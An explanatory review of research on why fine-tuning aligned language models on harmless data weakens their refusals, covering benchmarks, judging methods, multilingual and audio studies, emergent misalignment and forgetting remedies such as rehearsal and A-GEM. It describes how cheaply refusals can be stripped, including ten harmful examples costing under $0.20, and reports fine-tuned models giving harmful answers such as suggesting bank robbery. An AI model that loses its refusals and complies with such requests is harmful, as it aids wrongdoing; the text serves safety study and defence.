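# Why fine-tuning on harmless data makes language models less safe

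## Safety training, fine-tuning and the terms used

Companies that release chat models train them to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, such as those for malware or help with fraud. A language model with both kinds of training is called an *aligned model*. Businesses and researchers often train an aligned model further on a smaller dataset of their own, to adapt it to a task such as customer service or school arithmetic. This further training, called *fine-tuning*, changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers it uses to compute its output. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the dataset contains nothing harmful. After one pass through a popular dataset of everyday instructions, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo fully carried out 31.8% of harmful test requests,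 up from 5.5%. Other groups have since found the effect in other models, but they disagree on its cause.

In this literature, a *refusal* is an answer that declines the request. *Compliance* means doing what the request asks, whether it is harmless or harmful.

### From pretrained model to aligned model

A language model is first trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one). The resulting pretrained model can continue a text plausibly, but it does not reliably follow instructions. It also has no safety guardrails, as Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*.

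The next stage is instruction tuning, in which developers collect requests, pair them with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. Some of the requests are harmful, and the answers paired with those are refusals. Training on these examples is the simplest form of *safety training*, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Companies seldom publish this stage in full, so Hsiung and colleagues built their own. They took the pretrained 7-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2 and trained it on 52,000 ordinary conversations, with or without the answers that Meta's own chat model gives to about 7,700 harmful prompts. The model's harmfulness score was 63.33% without these safety examples and 3.33% with all of them.

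Many developers then add preference training, which uses pairs of answers to the same request and adjusts the model's weights to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on these pairs. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, then trains the chat model to produce answers that the separate model rates highly. Either method can teach refusal. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), for example, the model being trained writes several answers to each harmful prompt. If one answer is a refusal and another is unsafe, the refusal is labelled as preferred and the unsafe answer as rejected.

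Safety examples make up only a small part of this training. They can be counted for the Olmo models because the research institute Ai2 publishes its training recipe. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), safety prompts made up 89,642 of the 2,268,468 instruction-tuning prompts (about 4%) for the 7-billion-weight reasoning model, and 11,881 of the 200,000 preference-training prompts (about 6%). A last stage of reinforcement learning used about 105,000 prompts on mathematics, code, precise instructions and general chat, with no safety category. The model's score on Ai2's safety tests still rose slightly in that stage, from 67.7 to 70.7, so later training without a safety category does not necessarily make a model less safe. None of the sources for the 378,301 preference pairs used in the earlier and smaller OLMo 2 1B has a safety label, though *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different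 Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that some pairs reuse safety prompts from the instruction stage.

Safety examples are few because people mostly want something other than refusal from a model, and because a model that sees too many refusals in training tends to decline harmless requests as well. Refusal also seems to take few examples to teach. In the experiment by Hsiung and colleagues, 1,000 randomly chosen safety examples brought the harmfulness score down from 63.33% to 21.67%, and 5,000 brought it to 6.67%. This leaves open whether behaviour learned from so few examples is also easy to lose. That question matters for the view that fine-tuning causes *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of an earlier learned behaviour when a network trains on something else.

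### The loss and the gradient step

Fine-tuning on a customer's dataset usually repeats the procedure of instruction tuning with new examples. Each example consists of a request $x_i$ and a target answer $a_i$, and training lowers the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(a_i \mid x_i),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $p_\theta(a_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model, given the request, produces exactly the target answer. That probability is a product over the answer's tokens, so its logarithm is a sum over them. A target token to which the model already gives probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. The tokens of the request add nothing.

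No term in this formula concerns harmful requests. If the dataset contains no such requests, a model that refuses all of them can have the same loss as a model that refuses none. Any change in refusals is therefore a side effect of learning something else.

The *gradient* of the loss is the direction in weight space along which the loss rises fastest. A *gradient step* moves the weights the opposite way:

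$$\theta' = \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta L(\theta).$$

The *learning rate* $\eta$ sets how far the weights move in each step. Qi and colleagues used $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for their main benign runs on Llama 2, following the official guidelines. Optimisers such as AdamW rescale the step separately for each weight, which complicates the formula without changing the idea. A single example gives a noisy gradient, so each step averages over several examples. The *batch size* is the number of examples in that average. When a large batch does not fit in memory, the software can add up gradients from smaller batches before it takes a step, which is called *gradient accumulation*. An *epoch* is one pass through the whole dataset.

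Fine-tuning can take very few steps. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model on 100 examples, in batches of 20, for 5 epochs. That is 5 steps per epoch and 25 in all. They also ran one epoch over entire datasets in batches of 128, which takes about 390 steps for a dataset of 50,000 examples. The short run has far fewer steps but shows the model every example five times, so a difference in safety between two such runs may not come only from the choice of examples.

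*Full-parameter* training lets every weight change. *LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds on:

$$W' = W + s\,BA.$$

Here $s$ is a fixed scaling factor, and the rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and of rows in $A$. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) used a rank of 32 in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, that means training 262,144 numbers, about 1.6% of the full 16.8 million. Training so few numbers can still weaken refusals. Domingues and colleagues cite earlier studies in which LoRA, too, had this effect.

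### Training data and test prompts

*Benign data* are training examples in which neither the request nor the answer is harmful. Three datasets recur in the experiments.

- **Alpaca** holds about 52,000 requests with answers that an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, generated. A typical item might ask for three ways to make a small kitchen feel larger, with a short list as the answer.
- **Dolly** holds about 15,000 items that employees of the software company Databricks wrote. One might supply a paragraph on the history of a canal and ask when the canal opened, with a one-sentence answer.
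- **GSM8K** consists of school word problems with worked solutions. A baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each and sells 15 rolls; how many remain? The solution multiplies 4 by 6, subtracts 15 and ends with 9. Recent safety studies such as *DataRx* (2026) use it to represent fine-tuning for a specific task.

The published versions of Alpaca and Dolly contain some harmful material, so He et al. used keywords to remove entries with malicious prompts or explicitly harmful information. They also removed examples whose wording marked them as safety training, with phrases such as "I cannot provide guidance". As a result, the model saw few if any refusals during fine-tuning, whereas a company's own dataset might contain some refusals.

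Researchers test models on two collections of harmful requests. *AdvBench* contains 520 direct instructions to help with various kinds of wrongdoing. Qi and colleagues compiled the other collection from the uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. It has 330 requests, 30 in each of 11 categories, and later papers, including *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025), call it *HEx-PHI*. Its categories range from child abuse and malware to political campaigning and tailored financial advice. Not everyone would call the last two harmful in the same sense as the first two, but a failure rate on HEx-PHI combines all the categories.

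### Judging the answers

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, write the *attack success rate* (ASR) as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} S\big(f(h_i)\big),$$

where $h_1, \dots, h_K$ are the harmful test requests, $f(h_i)$ is the model's answer, and $S$ equals 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one. All the difficulty lies in $S$.

A simple method is to search each answer for stock refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry". Qi and colleagues tried a list of 49 such keywords and counted an answer as unsafe if it contained none of them. They found that this misclassified both safe and unsafe answers. When asked for a scientific-sounding article linking vaccines to autism, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote an article concluding that there was no good evidence of a link. The method counted it as unsafe because it contained no stock phrase. Another answer gave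 advice on smuggling drugs through airport security, but the method counted it as safe because it included the word "illegal", which is on the list.

The alternative is to have a second language model judge the answers. Qi and colleagues gave GPT-4 the provider's usage policy, the request, the answer and a scoring guide from 1 (the model declines) to 5 (the model does everything the request asks). The average over all test requests is the *harmfulness score*. The percentage of answers scored 5 is comparable to an ASR, and both He and colleagues and Kim and colleagues compute their judge-based ASR this way. This criterion is strict, because an answer scored 4 under the guide of Qi and colleagues already includes explicitly prohibited content but does not count. He and colleagues, whose judge was GPT-3.5, also lowered the score of repetitive or very vague answers, whereas a keyword search would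 count even meaningless text as a successful attack.

The measured rate of harmful responses depends considerably on the judging method. Qi and colleagues report that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo for one epoch on Alpaca raised the rate from 11.21% to 44.55% by keywords, and from 5.50% to 31.80% by the GPT-4 judge. Keywords give the higher rate in both cases, but after training on ten openly harmful examples the judge does, with 88.80% against 76.97% by keywords. Percentages from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers use the same judging method and test requests, which they often do not.

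### Harmful data, benign data and emergent misalignment

The most direct way to remove refusals is to fine-tune on harmful examples. Qi and colleagues did this with 10 to 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than $0.20 and raised the share of its answers with the top harmfulness score from 1.8% to 88.8%. For the Llama 2 chat model, five gradient steps, each on all ten examples, raised the share from 0.3% to 50.0%. The change is startlingly fast, but it is in the expected direction because the models were trained on harmful answers. The loss of refusals after benign fine-tuning needs an explanation because benign data contain no such answers.

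A separate term, *emergent misalignment*, refers to broad bad behaviour after training on narrow bad examples. In the first such experiment, which Domingues and colleagues summarise, OpenAI's GPT-4o was fine-tuned only on insecure code and then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result with bad advice in several fields. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested ideas such as robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct advice about the same subjects did not have this effect.

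Two further results from Wang and colleagues show that emergent misalignment cannot just be weakened refusal under another name. They repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never had training to refuse harmful requests, and misalignment emerged there to a similar degree, although the model had no such training to lose. They also found that 200 benign examples were enough to suppress the misalignment of a model trained on insecure code. Benign fine-tuning, in other words, can repair the one problem while it causes the other. (Their test looked for malicious or unethical content in answers to 44 questions, so it does not tell us how often the repaired model would refuse a harmful request.)

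The literature does not always distinguish the two. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) studies both and defines them separately, but *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) applies "emergent misalignment" to the safety loss that follows fine-tuning on "seemingly benign" datasets. Those datasets include bad medical advice, risky financial advice and 100 Alpaca examples selected for their resemblance to harmful ones. Only the Alpaca examples are benign in the sense defined above, because the medical and financial advice could hurt someone who followed it.

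## How much safety ordinary fine-tuning removes

Qi and colleagues first measured the effect in 2023, when they tried to fine-tune models as a well-meaning customer would. They trained all the weights of the Llama 2 chat model for one epoch on Alpaca and on Dolly, following the official guidelines and using a batch size of 128. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which let them choose only the number of epochs. They also connected Llama 2 to an image encoder and trained it on LLaVA-Instruct, a dataset of questions and answers about pictures. Each model answered the HEx-PHI requests before and after training, and GPT-4 judged the answers. The system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes every conversation) was the same in both tests, so it cannot account for the change.

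| Model | Training data | Answers scored 5, before | Answers scored 5, after | Mean score, before | Mean score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 1.29 | 2.47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 1.25 | 2.11 |
| Llama 2 chat, 7B | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% | 1.05 | 1.79 |
| Llama 2 chat, 7B | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% | 1.05 | 1.61 |
| Llama 2 chat, 7B | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% | 1.05 | 1.95 |

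Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the number of harmful requests that Llama 2 fully carried out from 1 to 53 out of 330. Even the least safe of the models fine-tuned on ordinary data fully carried out only about a third of the requests, whereas training on 100 openly harmful examples brought the rate to 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80.0% for Llama 2. Longer training on Alpaca did not steadily increase the rate. Qi and colleagues suspect that a model trained for many epochs overfits and then answers all requests badly, including harmful ones.

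In all five benign runs, safety seemed to suffer most in four categories: malware, fraud and deception, economic harm, and political campaigning. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety training may have covered these categories less well, or that the pretraining text may have been skewed. They rule out random noise because the pattern recurs across both models and all three datasets. However, every run used the same 30 requests per category, so the pattern could partly reflect how those requests are worded.

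### Newer models and other languages

Both of those models are now old, but Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, tested six newer small models (0.6 to 4 billion weights) from Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 families. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 harmless examples modelled on Dolly, checked by hand that none touched on safety, and translated them into eight languages, from Spanish and Chinese to Irish and Tagalog. They fine-tuned each model with LoRA three times in English and in each of these eight languages.

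The test was SORRY-Bench, a collection of 440 harmful requests on 44 topics. It comes with a Mistral 7B model trained to judge whether an answer complies with the request. Native speakers corrected the translated requests. Every model was tested in English and in the language of its fine-tuning.

Gemma 3 1B changed the most. In the English test, it complied with 30.2% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 65.5% after one epoch of English data, and 76.8% after one epoch of Hindi data. Llama 3.2 1B's rate rose from 34.5% to 38.4% with English data and to 50.5% with Hindi data. Training in a language other than English usually changed the compliance rate more than training in English did, whether the rate rose or fell.

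In the study's most striking result, Gemma 3 4B's compliance with harmful requests rose fourfold after Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned and tested it in Portuguese. Large ratios are easier to reach outside English because models usually complied with fewer harmful requests there before fine-tuning. The result still matters in practice, because a developer who fine-tuned and tested the same model only in English would have seen hardly any change and concluded that fine-tuning was harmless.

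Some models complied with fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning. Qwen3 0.6B complied with 83.2% of them before fine-tuning, 69.8% after English data and 36.5% after Hindi. It also complied with fewer harmless requests, so the most likely explanation is that training damaged the model rather than making it safer. Damage may not fully explain the results for the Qwen family. In a smaller experiment, Qwen models with 8 billion and 14 billion weights also complied with fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning, while Llama 3.1 8B complied with more. Qwen models generally start from a higher rate of harmful compliance, so they have less refusal to lose.

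The size of these effects depends on the strength of the training. Hawkins and colleagues used a LoRA scaling factor of 8 ($s$ in the earlier formula) in their main runs. With a factor of 2, English data raised the compliance of Gemma 3 1B from 30.2% to 44.1%, which is less than half the rise in the main run but not negligible.

### Models that listen

The highest rate of harmful answers after fine-tuning on benign data in the recent literature is 87.12%, from Kimi-Audio, a model that takes speech as input. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) fine-tuned Kimi-Audio and two other speech-input models on harmless spoken questions, then played them the AdvBench requests in a synthetic voice. Before fine-tuning, Kimi-Audio gave harmful answers to 4.62% of the requests.

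Roh and colleagues got that number by fine-tuning on the quarter of the dataset whose transcripts were closest in meaning to harmful requests, so it does not describe ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a random quarter of the same dataset left Kimi-Audio at 5.38%, barely above its level before fine-tuning.

Training on random data gives a fairer picture of what an unsuspecting user would see, and the results are mixed. Roh and colleagues trained each model on a random 25%, 50% and 75% of the dataset and tested it on AdvBench and a second collection, SafetyBench. The rate of harmful answers rose in 15 of these 18 comparisons. On AdvBench, it rose from 7.69% to between 14% and 25% for NVIDIA's Audio Flamingo 3, and from 0.19% to between 5% and 12% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni. Kimi-Audio's results were erratic, with a rate of 2.88% after training on half the data and 32.69% after three quarters.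 One figure for each condition is not enough to separate the effect of the extra data from chance.

Roh and colleagues argue that speech models are vulnerable because they learned to refuse from text, and nobody reinforced the refusals with spoken examples. The results for Audio Flamingo 3 fit this account. Training it on a selected quarter of the data as audio raised its AdvBench rate to 20.19%, while training it on written transcripts of the same examples lowered the rate to 2.12%. Qwen2.5-Omni showed the reverse, with 9.42% after audio and 16.35% after text, so speech alone cannot explain the vulnerability. Roh and colleagues attribute the difference to how each model converts sound into input for its language model.

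### Narrow tasks and specialist subjects

Alpaca and Dolly are general collections of instructions, but many businesses fine-tune a model for a single task. The best-known result on single-task fine-tuning is reassuring. In *Do as I Do (Safely)*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model for one epoch on each of seven task datasets, including GSM8K, true-or-false questions, multiple-choice questions and sentence completion. With the usual prompt format for each task, the rate of harmful answers to AdvBench stayed at 0% in every case. On a second set of harmful questions, the original model's rate was 19%, and every fine-tuned model's rate was lower. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on one of the datasets, PIQA, which covers everyday physical common sense. The model's AdvBench rate rose from 0% to 0.19%, or one request out of 520.

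Eiras and colleagues conclude that ordinary users are unlikely to make a model harmful by accident in this way, and they contrast their zeros with the 16.1% and 12.1% that Qi and colleagues found for Alpaca and Dolly. The contrast is weaker than it looks because Qi and colleagues measured those percentages on HEx-PHI with a different judge, not on AdvBench as Eiras and colleagues state. A model could still refuse AdvBench's blunt requests but comply with HEx-PHI's requests about political campaigning or financial advice.

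However, an earlier study by Kaifeng Lyu and colleagues found that the same Llama 2 model did become less safe after training on GSM8K, as Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues recount in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025).

The effect of such data usually seems to be small in more recent models. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained two Llama and two Qwen3 models on GSM8K and tested them on 1,840 harmful requests from four collections. For each model, they report the version that solved the most mathematics problems, the one a practitioner would keep. The share of harmful answers rose from 9.4% to 11.2% for Llama 3.2 1B, from 5.1% to 6.9% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.8% to 7.0% for Qwen3 8B. It fell from 27.0% to 8.5% for Qwen3 4B, whose accuracy on the task went up, so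 the drop does not appear to come from damage to the model.

Fine-tuning on specialist subjects has had similarly modest effects. Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Accidental Vulnerability*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 500 legal examples, about 500 on cybersecurity and about 1,100 on electrical engineering. Their main test used jailbreaks, which are harmful requests with wording added to get past a model's refusals. They did not test plain harmful requests. The original model already failed 18.8% of the time on average. The average rose to 20.0% after fine-tuning on engineering, 21.7% after law or cybersecurity, and 20.4% after Alpaca.

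The percentages are based on 80 test requests under each of three kinds of jailbreak, so the largest of these increases is 7 more successful attacks out of 240. Pandey and colleagues call this increased vulnerability, which overstates such a small difference. By comparison, two openly harmful datasets raised the average to 42.5% and 61.7%. The domain results may understate the effect of longer training, because Pandey and colleagues stopped each run once the loss had fallen to a fixed value.

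### Commercial fine-tuning services

Customers who fine-tune a commercial model send their data to the provider, which runs the training where they cannot see it. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found a large loss of safety in GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuned this way. Two years later, Fraser and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on the same two datasets for five epochs and found no such loss. On average, the fine-tuned models complied with fewer of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench than the original model did, though scores varied a lot between runs.

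This is a real null result for the service, but it reveals little about the model. OpenAI's log for each training job showed that the company evaluated the new model against its usage policies before releasing it to the customer. Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI also applied some safety measure during training or when the model answered. They could not tell whether GPT-4o mini kept its refusals by itself or whether OpenAI had put them back. (The testing had an awkward moment of its own. OpenAI warned the researchers that they had broken its rule against political campaigning, almost certainly because of ten of the test questions, and they dropped those questions from the remaining tests.)

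A fine-tuned model can comply less often, as GPT-4o mini did, and still give worse answers when it does comply. Fraser and colleagues also measured how toxic the model's answers were when it complied with requests for hate speech. After training on Dolly, a few answers contained threats and sexual insults of a kind they had not seen from the original model.

### Why the percentages are hard to compare

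Hardly any two of these studies combine the same harmful requests with the same judge.

| Study | Harmful requests | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | 330, from HEx-PHI | GPT-4; only the top score of 5 counts |
| Hawkins and colleagues | 440, from SORRY-Bench, in nine languages | Mistral 7B, trained to detect compliance |
| Fraser and colleagues | 440, from SORRY-Bench, in English | the same |
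| Roh and colleagues | AdvBench and SafetyBench, read aloud | a classifier from the HarmBench test suite |
| Eiras and colleagues | AdvBench and a set of harmful questions | a HarmBench classifier |
| Pandey and colleagues | 80, with jailbreaks | a HarmBench classifier |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | 1,840, from four collections | Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier |

How often a model complies with harmful requests before fine-tuning depends largely on which requests the benchmark includes. SORRY-Bench includes requests for medical, legal and financial advice, which many models readily answer, so a 30% compliance rate before fine-tuning is unremarkable there but would be alarming on AdvBench.

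The effect of fine-tuning also varies by chance. To measure this variation, Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on Alpaca and on Dolly, five times for each combination of model and dataset, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices a training program makes. After four epochs on Dolly, two Llama models that differed only in their seed complied with 73% and 82% of harmful requests. The compliance rate rose in every combination. The paper calls both models instruction-tuned, but its download links lead to the pretrained versions. If Fraser and colleagues used those, the models had little refusal training to lose, and the rise is less informative about safety than the spread between runs.

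Repeating the test on the same model also gave different scores, because models usually pick their words partly at random. When asked to insult Asian students, one fine-tuned Llama model scolded the user one time and produced xenophobic abuse another time.

A spread of nine points is too small to explain a rise from 5.5% to 31.8%, but it is about as large as the gap between Alpaca and Dolly in the GPT-3.5 results, and larger than any average change that Pandey and colleagues found for specialist data. We can therefore have little confidence in rankings of harmless datasets that are based on one run per dataset.

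Changing the test or the judge can even reverse a result. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, the final model was clearly safer than the original on SORRY-Bench requests but less safe on BeaverTails requests. They also used two judges to score answers from models trained on Alpaca. The SORRY-Bench judge, which detects compliance, generally flagged a larger share of answers than Llama Guard, which detects harm, because an answer can engage with a harmful request and still be safe. For Llama 3.2 1B, the shares flagged by the two judges often moved in opposite directions during training.

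The most serious difficulty arises when fine-tuning damages the model itself. One of the task datasets in the same study, ARC, contains multiple-choice school science questions, each answered with a single letter. After training on it, Qwen3 4B tended to answer harmful requests with a single letter too. These answers can't help anyone do harm, but Llama Guard labelled many of them unsafe. By its count, the share of harmful answers rose from 27.0% to 48.7% for Qwen3 4B and from 6.8% to 35.8% for Qwen3 8B. Taken at face value, these increases would make ARC one of the most dangerous training datasets in this literature.

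A judge that checks only for compliance can also overstate a model's safety. Hawkins and colleagues found that compliance with harmful requests often dropped to zero after five epochs, probably because the models could no longer answer anything properly.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should measure safety and capability together. They propose choosing the training settings by accuracy on the task, as a practitioner would, and reporting the perplexity of the answers. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to another language model, so a high value is a rough sign of gibberish. The choice of settings also affects how much safety is lost. In their experiments, harmful answers generally became more common in the first two epochs and then less common again, while accuracy on the task kept rising. The final versions of both 8-billion-weight models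 were about as safe, on average, as the originals. A study that stops after one epoch may therefore test a model when it is close to its least safe. But Fraser and colleagues saw no such recovery over five epochs with their open models, and nobody has yet explained why safety recovers in some cases and not in others.

Perplexity can flag a stray letter but not a fluent answer that is useless, and it can't be used to tell which judge is right. A simpler check is whether the model still complies with harmless requests. Hawkins and colleagues did this for Gemma 3 1B. Fine-tuning hardly changed its compliance with harmless requests but more than doubled its compliance with harmful ones, so the loss of refusals in that model was real.

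## The view that safety training is forgotten for lack of rehearsal

Neural networks tend to lose skills that they stop practising, and on this view refusing harmful requests is one of those skills. Datasets such as Alpaca and GSM8K give an aligned model little or no practice at refusing, and the fine-tuning loss does not measure whether it still refuses. The model uses the same weights for all its tasks, so an update that improves its answers to arithmetic problems will usually change its answers to requests for malware too. After several hundred such updates, its refusal behaviour will probably have changed.

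When Qi and colleagues reported the effect in 2023, they named catastrophic forgetting and a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness as two possible causes. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treat safety training as a first task and the customer's data as a second, and ask how a model can learn the second without forgetting the first.

If this view is right, mixing earlier safety examples into the new data, which researchers call *rehearsal* or *replay*, should preserve refusals. Penalising changes to the important weights should also work. New data that require little change in the model's behaviour should do little harm.

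### From interference to elastic weight consolidation

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the general problem in 1989 as "catastrophic interference". It arises when a network learns two tasks one after the other, because training on the second changes weights that the first depends on.

Rehearsal is the obvious remedy, but old examples are not always available. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), James Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed a method that does without them during later training, called *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC). It adds a penalty to the new loss:

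$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2.$$

Here $\theta_i^{\text{old}}$ is the value of weight $i$ after training on the old task, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $F_i$ is the weight's entry on the diagonal of the *Fisher information matrix*, which measures how strongly the model's outputs change when its weights move in each direction. The penalty lets weights that hardly affect the old task move freely and pulls the others back toward their old values.

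Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication with the same title, confirmed that EWC reduces forgetting on sequences of altered handwritten digits, though it slightly hinders learning the new task. The networks they used are tiny compared with a language model. The review *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) calls EWC promising but notes open questions about how widely it applies.

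### How a step on one loss changes another

Write $L_{\text{safe}}$ for the loss on safety examples and $g_{\text{safe}}$ for its gradient, and let $g_{\text{new}}$ be the gradient of the loss on the customer's data. One fine-tuning step moves the weights by $-\eta g_{\text{new}}$. A Taylor expansion gives the effect on the safety loss:

$$L_{\text{safe}}(\theta - \eta g_{\text{new}}) \approx L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) - \eta\, g_{\text{safe}}\cdot g_{\text{new}} + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g_{\text{new}}^{\top} H g_{\text{new}}.$$

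$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L_{\text{safe}}$, which describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. For a small learning rate, the middle term dominates. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their dot product is positive and the step lowers the safety loss, even though the data contain no refusals. If they point in broadly opposite directions, the step raises it.

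At a minimum of the safety loss, $g_{\text{safe}}$ is zero and only the curvature term remains. That term cannot be negative there, so to second order no step can lower the safety loss and most will raise it. EWC's penalty estimates this term, using the Fisher values in place of $H$.

If a model has only two weights and its safety loss is $L_{\text{safe}} = 5w_1^2 + 0.05w_2^2$, the loss has its minimum at $(0, 0)$ and curves 100 times more sharply along $w_1$ than along $w_2$. When the weights are at $(0.2, 0)$, the loss is 0.2 and its gradient is $(2, 0)$. If the gradient on the new data is $(3, 4)$, the dot product of the two gradients is 6. A training step on the new data with $\eta = 0.1$ then changes the safety loss by $-0.6$ through the first-order term and by $+0.458$ through the curvature term, so the loss falls to 0.058. If the gradient on the new data is $(-3, 4)$ instead, the dot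 product is $-6$, both terms are positive, and the loss rises to 1.258.

From the minimum, steps of the same size in three directions raise the safety loss by different amounts. A step along the gradient $(5, 0)$ raises it to 1.25, one along $(3, 4)$ raises it to 0.458, and one along $(0, 5)$ raises it to only 0.0125. A second step along $(3, 4)$ brings the loss to 1.832, four times its value after the first step, because the loss grows with the square of the distance from the minimum.

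Rehearsal can take little compute in such a case. After the single step along $(3, 4)$, the weights are at $(-0.3, -0.4)$. One step on the safety loss moves them to $(0, -0.396)$, which removes 98% of the damage and keeps nearly all of the movement along $w_2$. The step also undoes the movement along $w_1$, which matters if the new task needed it.

A real aligned model probably does not sit at the minimum of the safety loss alone. Developers usually train on safety examples and ordinary requests together, and training settles where the two gradients cancel. If the customer's data resemble those ordinary requests, $g_{\text{new}}$ is roughly $-g_{\text{safe}}$, and even the first step raises the safety loss because there are no longer safety examples in the mixture to offset it. This is a good reason to blame the lack of rehearsal in particular and not just further training in general, although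 a large model that fits both kinds of example well will have very little of either gradient left, so the effect will be small.

### Does rehearsal keep refusals?

Qi and colleagues mixed safety examples into Alpaca and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on the combined data for one epoch. Training on Alpaca alone had raised the share of test answers with the top harmfulness score from 5.5% to 31.8%. The share was 21.8% with 250 safety examples, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000. Rehearsal therefore prevented less than half of the increase, and 1,000 examples worked no better than 250.

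They were not surprised, because OpenAI had aligned the original model with RLHF, whereas the added examples provided only instruction tuning. The examples also came from a public dataset, not OpenAI's own training data, so the model was practising something similar to what it had learned rather than rehearsing it in the strict sense.

Alssum and colleagues avoided this problem by doing the safety training themselves. They aligned the pretrained Llama 2 7B on 10,000 examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that look harmful. They then trained it with LoRA for three epochs on 5,000 GSM8K problems, 5,000 film-review sentences to label as positive or negative, or 10,000 Python tasks. For methods that used stored safety examples, they took a number equal to 5% of the new dataset from the original safety data. The table gives the average ASR on AdvBench,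 HEx-PHI and a third collection, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge.

| Method | What it adds to fine-tuning | GSM8K | Film reviews | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | Nothing | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% |
| Dark Experience Replay (DER) | Keeps the model's raw output scores on stored safety examples close to their old values | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| A-GEM | Removes the part of a step that conflicts with the gradient on stored safety examples | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
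| Learning without Forgetting (LwF) | Keeps internal activations on the new data close to their old values | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| EWC | Penalises movement of weights that matter for safety | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% |

DER nearly eliminated the loss of safety but lowered GSM8K accuracy from 24.8% to 22.0%. Even when Alssum and colleagues replaced a tenth of the maths data with harmful examples, 50 stored safety examples kept the ASR at 3.5%.

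The A-GEM result is more informative about the cause. Whenever $g_{\text{new}} \cdot g_{\text{safe}}$ is negative, A-GEM replaces the new gradient with

$$g_{\text{new}} - \frac{g_{\text{new}}\cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\lVert g_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2}\, g_{\text{safe}},$$

which has a dot product of zero with $g_{\text{safe}}$. It never trains the model on a refusal. It only blocks the part of each step that would, to first order, raise the safety loss. That this brought the ASR from 66.0% to 0.9% suggests that most of the damage came through the middle term of the expansion.

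Learning without Forgetting (LwF) kept most refusals without using any safety examples, by holding the model's activations steady on arithmetic problems. This is some evidence against the view that a model must rehearse refusals to keep them. The loss of safety may depend instead on how far the new data move the model, in which case rehearsal would be one of several ways to limit that movement.

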